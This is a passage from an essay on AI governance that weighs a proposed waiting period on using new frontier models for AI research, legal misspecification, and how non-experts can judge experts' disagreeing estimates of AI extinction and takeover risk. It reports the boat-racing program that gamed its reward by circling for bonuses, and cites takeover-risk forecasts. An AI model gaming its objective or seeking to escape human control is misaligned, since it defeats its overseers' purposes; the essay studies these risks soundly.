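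A good candidate is the waiting period proposed in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For 60 to 90 days after a company trains a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", nobody could use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks even a short delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

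### One rule in four parts

| Part of the proposal | What a non-expert can judge alone | What they can judge with help | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical facts: how much do models speed up AI research? | How uncertain the estimate is | What the tests measure and leave out | Unpublished data |
| Forecasts: how much time would the wait gain? | The arithmetic, and whether the result meets the aim | Which assumptions matter most | Whether the assumptions are true |
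| Institutions: would companies obey? | Who gains by cheating, and who checks | How a company could disguise forbidden work | What happens inside the company, unless inspectors can look |
| Values: how much risk is acceptable, and for whom? | The choice itself | The likely consequences of each choice | Nothing |

The wait makes sense only if AI already speeds up AI research a good deal. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic trying to find out. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

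Anyone can see from the range that this estimate is rough. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* also reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, for reasons a non-engineer can understand. People are bad at guessing how much more productive a tool makes them, and a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still spend the week waiting for an experiment to finish. With some help, a reader can also learn that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

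Readers have to take the rest on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A computer science professor who reads the public version is in much the same position as a bus driver, because more education wouldn't give either of them access to what was removed.

Someone also has to estimate how much time the wait would gain. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does this for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version. If an AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for a 60-day wait gives 360 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get 37 days for the 14-day wait and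 126 for the 60-day wait. Their figures are much lower because in their model researchers keep working during each wait with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumed that all progress would stop, an assumption he called optimistic.

A non-expert can follow this, and can compare the result with what Amodei wanted, which was an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining one year would take

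365 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 174 days,

or nearly twice the top of Amodei's range. He proposes other measures too, so this doesn't refute him, but the wait would evidently do only part of the work.

A non-expert might need help to notice that Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, which makes the two forecasts much closer to one opinion than to two. Whether the model resembles reality has to be taken on trust, and technical skill is less of a guarantee of good judgment here than one might expect. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

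Judging whether companies would obey the rule mostly requires an understanding of people. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts. Non-experts can see the problem with letting a company judge its own exemptions. OpenAI's safety framework has also, since 2025, allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but really uses another. An engineer could add that research on making a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so Anthropic's exemption can't cleanly separate safety work from other development.

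The remaining question is how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Waiting might delay a treatment that a dying patient needs, but it might also help prevent a disaster that would affect people in countries with no AI companies and no vote in Congress. Häggström's main objection to Amodei concerns this question. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do, whereas Amodei won't adopt the longer wait alone. Experts can describe the likely consequences of each policy, but knowing how a neural network works doesn't help anyone decide how much weight to give each person's interests.

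### How technical ignorance spoils a rule

The waiting period would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to turn that phrase into a test. Laws often regulate something easy to measure as a proxy for what lawmakers care about. Winter and Bullock, the legal scholars who recommend "radical optionality", call it "governance misspecification" when the proxy fails to serve that purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would score them by racing. The program learned to score more by circling endlessly to collect bonuses, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire, and it never finished the course.

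Nevada made a similar mistake in 2011, when it passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, a problem an engineer could have caught quickly. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

American export controls on supercomputers went wrong more slowly. They were meant to stop hostile countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers soon passed that limit, so officials raised it six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. The limit therefore grew

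85 billion ÷ 195 million ≈ 436-fold

in nine years, doubling about once a year. By then it hardly mattered where the limit was, because buyers could link many unrestricted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept this kind of limit until 2006 anyway. Nobody had to be ignorant in 1991 for this to happen, but somebody had to notice later that the proxy no longer worked.

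As methods improve, compute thresholds miss a growing number of dangerous models, and Winter and Bullock expect them to catch more harmless ones too as chips get cheaper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that thresholds can also miss fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for some purpose, because it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, addresses this by adding a developer's later fine-tuning to the total for the original training run. But a total based on training still misses what a finished model gains by working longer on each answer.

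A rule about "significantly greater capabilities" avoids some of this because it depends on what a model can do, but that is also hard to measure. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. But the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The new model might have been slightly worse than the old one or 11 times as good. METR has since added harder tasks, but those will presumably become too easy as well. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that measures also become less reliable once developers optimise for them. A company that wanted to avoid the wait could improve its model in small steps, since twelve improvements of 6% each would double its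 score without any one of them looking significant.

Winter and Bullock recommend that laws state their purpose, so that courts can interpret a proxy in light of it, and that agencies review and update proxies often. In a fairly encouraging example they give, the Commerce Department restricted AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia altered its chips to comply and kept selling them to China, and the department then banned the altered chips. But that took a year, much longer than a 60-day wait. Companies' own proposals don't help Congress much with this either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework from OpenAI and finds it far more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement methods and assessors, on which everything else depends.

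A simpler mistake is to confuse limits on building AI with limits on using it. 80,000 Hours says that when people hear "slow down AI", many imagine somebody switching off ChatGPT, though a ban on building anything more powerful would leave them free to use it as they do now. The waiting period would forbid only the use of a model for AI research, and only for a limited time. A company could still train a model whenever it liked, and a hospital could use it on the day it came out.

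A voter who misses this distinction may oppose the rule to protect a chatbot that it wouldn't affect. A legislator who misses it may write a limit on training compute, which wouldn't restrict how companies use finished models. Or the law might bind only the company that built the model, so a rival could buy access on the first day of sale and use it for its own research. The distinction also affects which objections are relevant. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes critics who say that constraining models obstructs useful products and does little to prevent harm. This objection is much stronger against a ban on releasing models than against a rule that doesn't restrict products.

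### Where technical skill gives no special authority

Lawyers are familiar with tricks like improving a model in small steps to avoid the waiting period. American banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000, so people with something to hide began splitting large deposits into small ones, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. A tax inspector would probably think of this problem, while an AI researcher who drafted the waiting period might not.

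Technical experts often make claims outside their field without saying so. Amodei, for example, writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and he also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He knows a great deal about whether AI can be built safely, which is a technical question. Whether a pause is feasible depends mostly on diplomacy and on what the Chinese government wants. Amodei began his career as a biologist, and he deserves no more deference on those subjects than any other well-informed businessman. Whether a pause is desirable depends partly on how someone weighs earlier cures against a lower risk of disaster.

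The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a well-known error of this kind in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within about five years AI would read scans better than they could. He was a pioneer of the technology, and it did become very good at reading some scans. But a labour economist who knew less about neural networks might have made a better forecast, because the demand for radiologists also depends on other things. Radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, regulators and insurers affect who may do what, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them. Nine years later, American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists, and Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly.

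History is similar. If someone argues that an AI treaty would work because nuclear inspections did, or would fail because inspections missed Iraq's programme, historians can judge whether the cases are alike. Ethics is a little different. Philosophers can point out contradictions in someone's views, but they have no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Lippmann, Dewey and their successors

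Political theorists have argued about this division of labour for a century. The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought modern government had outgrown what ordinary citizens could understand. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he proposed that independent experts establish the facts for officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he compared the citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row" and wanted the public to step in only occasionally, mainly to support or remove the people in charge. He didn't consider insiders wiser than anyone else, since they simply happen to be where they can see and act, and are outsiders on most other subjects. His account fits METR's report on Anthropic well, because even experts outside the company couldn't see the main evidence.

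The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to be governed by incompetent voters. He discusses giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge, or letting a council of competent citizens veto laws.

Nevada's driverless cars show why this is attractive. But Brennan's tests would cover basic political facts and social science, so someone could get full marks and still confuse training an AI model with using it. A test of knowledge about frontier AI would give extra power to people who mostly work for the companies in question. More than 1,300 of them signed the letter on pacing, so they don't simply vote for their employers' profits, but relying on that would be unwise. The philosopher David Estlund has a more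 basic objection, that being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over other people.

John Dewey, an American philosopher, accepted much of Lippmann's description of the public but rejected his remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he wrote that "the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He thought citizens must be able to judge how the results of research bear on their common concerns, but needn't be able to do the research themselves. He also warned that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with interests of its own.

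Frank Fischer, a political scientist, adds in *Citizens, Experts, and the Environment* (2000) that citizens often have factual knowledge that experts lack. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied an example from the Cumbrian hills, where British scientists told sheep farmers after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks. The scientists based this on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the acid peat of the hills it kept passing into the grass, and the last restrictions ended in 2012. They also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep wouldn't eat.

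Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) applies a view like Dewey's to AI. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who study an issue together and make recommendations. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and later to reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. In Xiyue's view, they are badly suited to investigating technical incidents, because that takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set in advance. Under this scheme, an assembly might decide what level of danger would justify lengthening the 60-day wait and for how long, and engineers would test the models.

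In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wants to ask the public worldwide what AI is for and what it must never do. She criticises a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI, and mention society only as the beneficiary.

Dewey's argument that the wearer knows best where a shoe pinches applies to some parts of AI better than others. Parents, nurses and translators already know what problems AI causes them, and legislators should ask them. But nobody has yet experienced the situation that Amodei's rule addresses. If recursive self-improvement goes badly, the public may experience the effects too late for that experience to be useful, so citizens depend on experts here much more than the Cumbrian farmers did.

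### Values inside the measurements

Xiyue's scheme works most easily if engineers can establish the facts without making any of the public's choices for it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't fully separate the two, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, it is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

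The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this would affect the waiting period. Its predecessor managed tasks of about 6 hours, and the estimate for the new model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Officials could agree on these figures and still disagree about the wait. Those who mainly feared needless delay would want proof that the new model was better, and they wouldn't impose the wait because the range went down to 5 hours. Those who mainly feared runaway progress would impose it because the new model might manage tasks 11 times as long.

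Choosing what to measure raises the same problem. METR's time horizons use a 50% success rate, but an employer might care only about tasks that a model completes 99% of the time, while a regulator worried about biological weapons might consider even a 1% success rate too high.

Legal definitions can contain larger choices that are easy to miss. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A thousand suicides to which a chatbot contributed wouldn't meet this definition if each was a separate incident. That limit may be sensible in a law about disasters, but engineers are no better placed than bereaved parents to decide which deaths the law should address.

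Even a simple count can depend on such decisions. In a study in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), Montreal residents compared pictures of public spaces from an image generator and from a version that Mushkani had retrained on local people's preferences. They preferred the retrained version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Support for the retrained version is 70% without the neutral answers and 33% with them. Mushkani includes them, arguing that a city needs to know about indifference and disagreement. Landemore sees a related problem in her own plan to have AI models summarise the public's answers. An investigation by The Economist found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with.

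Whether a model finished a task is still a fact, and so is the amount of compute that trained it. But designing the tests involves value judgments, which is a reason against asking the public about values only after the experts have finished measuring. An assembly considering the waiting period would need to say, before anyone ran the tests, whether it would rather delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The engineers could then choose a success rate and a margin of error to match.

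## How a non-expert can weigh experts who disagree

An assembly that has decided how cautious to be still needs to know how great the danger is, and experts disagree widely. Irving puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, while other well-informed people put it below 1%. The assembly's members can't do the research themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe.

### Goldman's tests and Anderson's

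Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes this problem in a form that many philosophers have since adopted. A novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, because someone who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that the reasons are good. He considers five kinds of evidence:

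1. the experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the most useful evidence. Novices can sometimes use it because some claims that only an expert could judge at first become easier to check with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that date will be able to see whether it happens.

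Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a checklist for people with a high-school education and web access. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of research in the field. She looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations out of context. She also asks whether experts respond to criticism. In her example, a man says that no fossils link one species to another. When a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged animal to modern whales, the man repeats his claim, and even a listener who knows no palaeontology can see that he hasn't answered.

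Finally, Anderson asks whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Laypeople should accept their view if nearly all of them agree, and suspend judgment otherwise. This works well for her main example, climate change, where a layperson can find an overwhelming consensus in a few minutes on Wikipedia. Experts have no such consensus on the dangers of AI.

### How far AI experts disagree

The most widely cited evidence is a survey of AI researchers. Its organiser ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences took part. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*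 (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

A survey's result depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. They are also more likely to become AI safety specialists, so surveys of those specialists have a similar problem.

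Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about disasters that were nearer in time and mostly smaller. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. For 18 of the 24, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even with practical precautions.

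The study counts either a million deaths or $100 billion of financial losses as a catastrophe, so a catastrophe in its sense need not involve mass death. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures summarise beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

Experts disagree about dates too. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel about artificial general intelligence. Its definition was demanding: a system on sale to the public had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80%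 chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, said 2047. People who quote the 2050 date often leave out the 80%. Taking both into account, the chance by 2050 is about

0.8 × 50% = 40%.

Some people who have worked on AI safety for years are much more worried than the typical researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, puts the odds of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and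 Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are at the other extreme.

| Who | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Specialists in the same contest | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median about 3% |
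| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | Within five years, business as usual | Mean 21.5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | If people build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Irving, 2026 | AI kills everyone | No date | About 50% |

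### Why they disagree

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the estimates describe different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "doom" for anything from extinction to a permanent loss of power, and make different assumptions about how institutions will respond. Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

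Not all the numbers come from calculations, either. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, Irving used to say the risk was between 10% and 90%, then decided it was more honest to give the middle. Someone whose range ran from 1% to 30% could reason the same way and say about 15%.

Moderate disagreements can also multiply. For AI to kill everyone, people have to build a system capable of it, the system has to pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and people have to fail to stop it. Suppose one expert puts these probabilities at 80%, 20% and 20%, each assuming the step before, and another puts them at 90%, 50% and 80%. Their totals are

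0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%.

They are eleven times apart, though neither thinks that any single step is absurd.

Growth has a similar effect. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that cheaper hardware, rising investment and better methods together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, or 100,000-fold over five years. If the true rate were fourfold a year, the five-year increase would be only about 1,000-fold. Genewein and colleagues warn that margins of error can widen so quickly that a median forecast may not help much with decisions.

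More evidence should narrow these gaps, but experts also disagree about what the evidence means. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted the effects of AI in several hypothetical situations. METR did this because people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about whether that ability would transform the economy.

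A larger exercise by the institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), brought together 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. After long discussion, neither side had moved much. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. So they disagreed largely about how soon things could go badly wrong.

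Anthropic found something similar when it surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each thought it could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a professional.

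TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if the staff's privileged access explained the gap, the groups should also have disagreed about what AI can do now. That is a good point, but access may still matter. Employees often try models before release, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes, and someone who has watched several generations improve may expect the next one to be better too. People who join an AI company probably also expected rapid progress before they applied.

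### Arguments and credentials

Anderson's test of responsiveness is fairly easy to apply to AI. In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict how the panel would judge future events, which isn't the same as asking what would happen. After critics complained, the institute corrected its report (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*), which is a reason to trust it more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology, have written an article with Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect superintelligence soon, about where they agree. Both pairs pass the test, so we can't use it to choose between their views, though we can use it to exclude people who ignore their critics.

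Goldman suggests that a novice can learn more by watching the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. But he warns that a quick and polished speaker may only be good at debating. A deeper difficulty is that a bad rebuttal can look like a good one to someone who doesn't know the subject, so the novice may need some of the expertise he lacks to use the test.

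Credentials don't settle much either. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both at the top of Anderson's scale, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Yet Hinton has warned for years that AI might wipe out humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the idea.

Her scale also assumes that a question belongs to one field. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether someone can build a system that outperforms people, and alignment researchers know most about whether its makers could control its aims. People who study security and politics know most about whether governments would stop it in time. In a survey of conference authors, only one of these groups answers every question. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. But Hinton's mistake about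 radiologists shows that knowing what the software can do isn't enough to predict how employers will use it.

It therefore helps to weigh each of an expert's statements separately. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, he was describing his own work, and few people are better placed to know. His figure of more than 10% also depends on what governments and rival companies will do, so it deserves less deference.

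### Counting heads

If most experts take one side, it seems natural to follow them. Goldman shows that this can go badly wrong. Suppose that an expert gives the right answer to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and that you begin undecided. If she says that a claim is true, the odds in its favour become 4 to 1. If an equally good expert has studied it separately and agrees, the odds become

4 × 4 = 16 to 1,

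or about 94%. But if he would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A thousand more followers wouldn't change them. What matters is how much likelier he is to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong.

Experts on AI read the same essays, use the same data and often work in the same few organisations. For example, two of the forecasts of how much time Amodei's waiting period would gain came from the same model. The Delphi study is harder to judge because its participants saw one another's answers between rounds, which helps people correct misunderstandings but also makes their final answers less independent. Goldman would give some extra weight to a participant who tested a colleague's reasons before accepting them and none to one who simply copied the answer, but nobody outside the study can tell how many did each.

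The 2022 tournament has the opposite problem. The organisers put specialists and superforecasters in teams and offered prizes for accuracy, hoping the two groups would converge. In most categories of risk they didn't, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The participants weren't merely following one another, but their disagreement leaves a non-expert with two well-informed groups and no majority worth counting.

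### What experts stand to gain

Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, because interests can affect which questions people ask and how they read an ambiguous result.

An AI company can benefit from both alarm and reassurance, whereas a drug company nearly always wants good news. Reassurance keeps customers and regulators calm. Alarm makes the product sound powerful, and opponents of regulation suspect that it also helps large companies get rules that burden their rivals. In a survey that Anthropic itself commissioned, reported in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology. That distrust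 is understandable, but non-experts can't infer from it whether the companies are exaggerating the danger or playing it down.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with 100 people whom Time magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared losing control of AI, while the influential group talked more about regulation. Moreira and colleagues suspect that this talk deflects attention from the pursuit of profit. That may sometimes be true, but the Time list also included academics and artists, and a difference in emphasis is weak evidence of a motive.

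A warning usually counts for more if the speaker loses something by giving it. An executive might warn of disaster 60% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, because warnings bring him attention either way. His warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. An engineer who would have to give up valuable shares to speak out might do so 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% if it weren't, so her warning multiplies the odds by 10. If a listener first put the probability of danger at 10%, the executive's warning would raise it to 14%, and the engineer's would raise it to 53%.

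Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, is more like the engineer. But the public hears from the people who resign and seldom from those who considered it and stayed. If one in a thousand employees would resign over a danger that didn't exist, a company of 5,000 would still produce five sincere warnings. Resigning over a danger is therefore good evidence that the person believes in it, and weaker evidence that it is real. Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he is a first-hand witness to how the companies behave, but this gives him no such advantage in predicting what superintelligence would do.

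Independent researchers have interests too. Goldman points out that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. An institute that studies human extinction would lose donors if everyone stopped worrying about it. But many of its staff could earn far more at an AI company, which suggests that they at least believe what they say.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions that 169 specialists and superforecasters answered in the 2022 tournament. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened,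 and superforecasters 9.7%.

Specialists' better forecasts about AI may not mean they deserve more trust on the subject. Perhaps they tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to progress quickly. They were also more hopeful than superforecasters about green technology, and there they did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a formula that extended current trends.

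Specialists have mostly moved their forecasts for advanced AI earlier. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at everything by 2061, and in the 2023 survey that date was 2047, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 to 2033 between January 2022 and June 2025. When forecasts keep moving in one direction, the forecasters have probably been reacting too slowly. But the direction can change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

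Short-range forecasts are still too cautious. When the institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. A forecast by Anthropic's staff may soon provide another test. Nine in ten of them expect AI to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

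None of this does much to settle the dispute about extinction. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk. Non-experts also can't check extinction forecasts against the outcome, as they can with the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check. If it doesn't, that won't show Irving was wrong, because he gave survival a 50% chance.

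### Adopting the average or thinking for oneself

Since these tests often don't show which expert to trust, a non-expert could adopt the experts' average view. Suppose three experts predict an event for 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it happens in 2035. Their squared errors are 25, 25 and 225, an average of about 92. Their average prediction, 2040, has a squared error of only 25. By this measure, the average prediction is never less accurate than the experts are on average, and its advantage grows as their predictions differ more. In the tournament, the median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

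In 2005 the philosopher Michael Huemer made a broader case for deference. People who examine a controversial issue for themselves, he argued, are usually less likely to reach the truth than people who ask the experts, because the experts know more and have thought about it longer. It would be odd for an assembly to study AI for a few weekends and then trust its own estimate over everyone else's.

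Critics reply that averaging doesn't remove a mistake the experts share, as happened with the forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad. It also isn't obvious which average to use. The researchers' median of 5% reflects a typical respondent, while their mean of 16.2% gives weight to the minority who are very worried. And averaging works only if the experts haven't all been deferring to one another.

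Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that outsiders can sometimes beat official experts who have little incentive to be right. He had believed economics bloggers who said the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and Japan's economy did better after the bank changed its policy. But some of those bloggers were economists, so he was choosing between experts more than thinking for himself. People also tend to remember the times they were right and the experts were wrong.

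Non-experts can also treat experts as advisers. A patient whose doctors disagree can ask each of them for reasons instead of averaging their opinions, and find out whether they disagree about the diagnosis or about how much pain is worth enduring. An assembly could do the same by asking Irving and a sceptic for separate estimates of each step towards disaster. It might discover that they agree about the technology but disagree about whether governments would react in time, a question its members are better able to judge.

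Anderson's advice to suspend judgment still seems right about the probability itself, but a government can act without deciding who is right. By the same reasoning that could justify a register of chips, a precaution that costs a thousandth of the harm from a disaster, and would prevent one disaster in ten, is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above

0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 1%.

The median AI researcher, Hubinger and Irving would all support a precaution that a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify. Only someone as confident as the superforecasters that disaster is unlikely would reject it. If the precaution cost thirty times as much, it would take a 30% chance of disaster to justify it, and the assembly would have to decide whether to believe Irving or the typical researcher.

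## What the public thinks, and how its views change after study and discussion

In polls, most Americans say AI is moving too fast. It is harder to establish what they want done about it, because a change in a question's wording can turn a large majority into a minority. Some researchers have therefore given people time to study a subject before asking for their views.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

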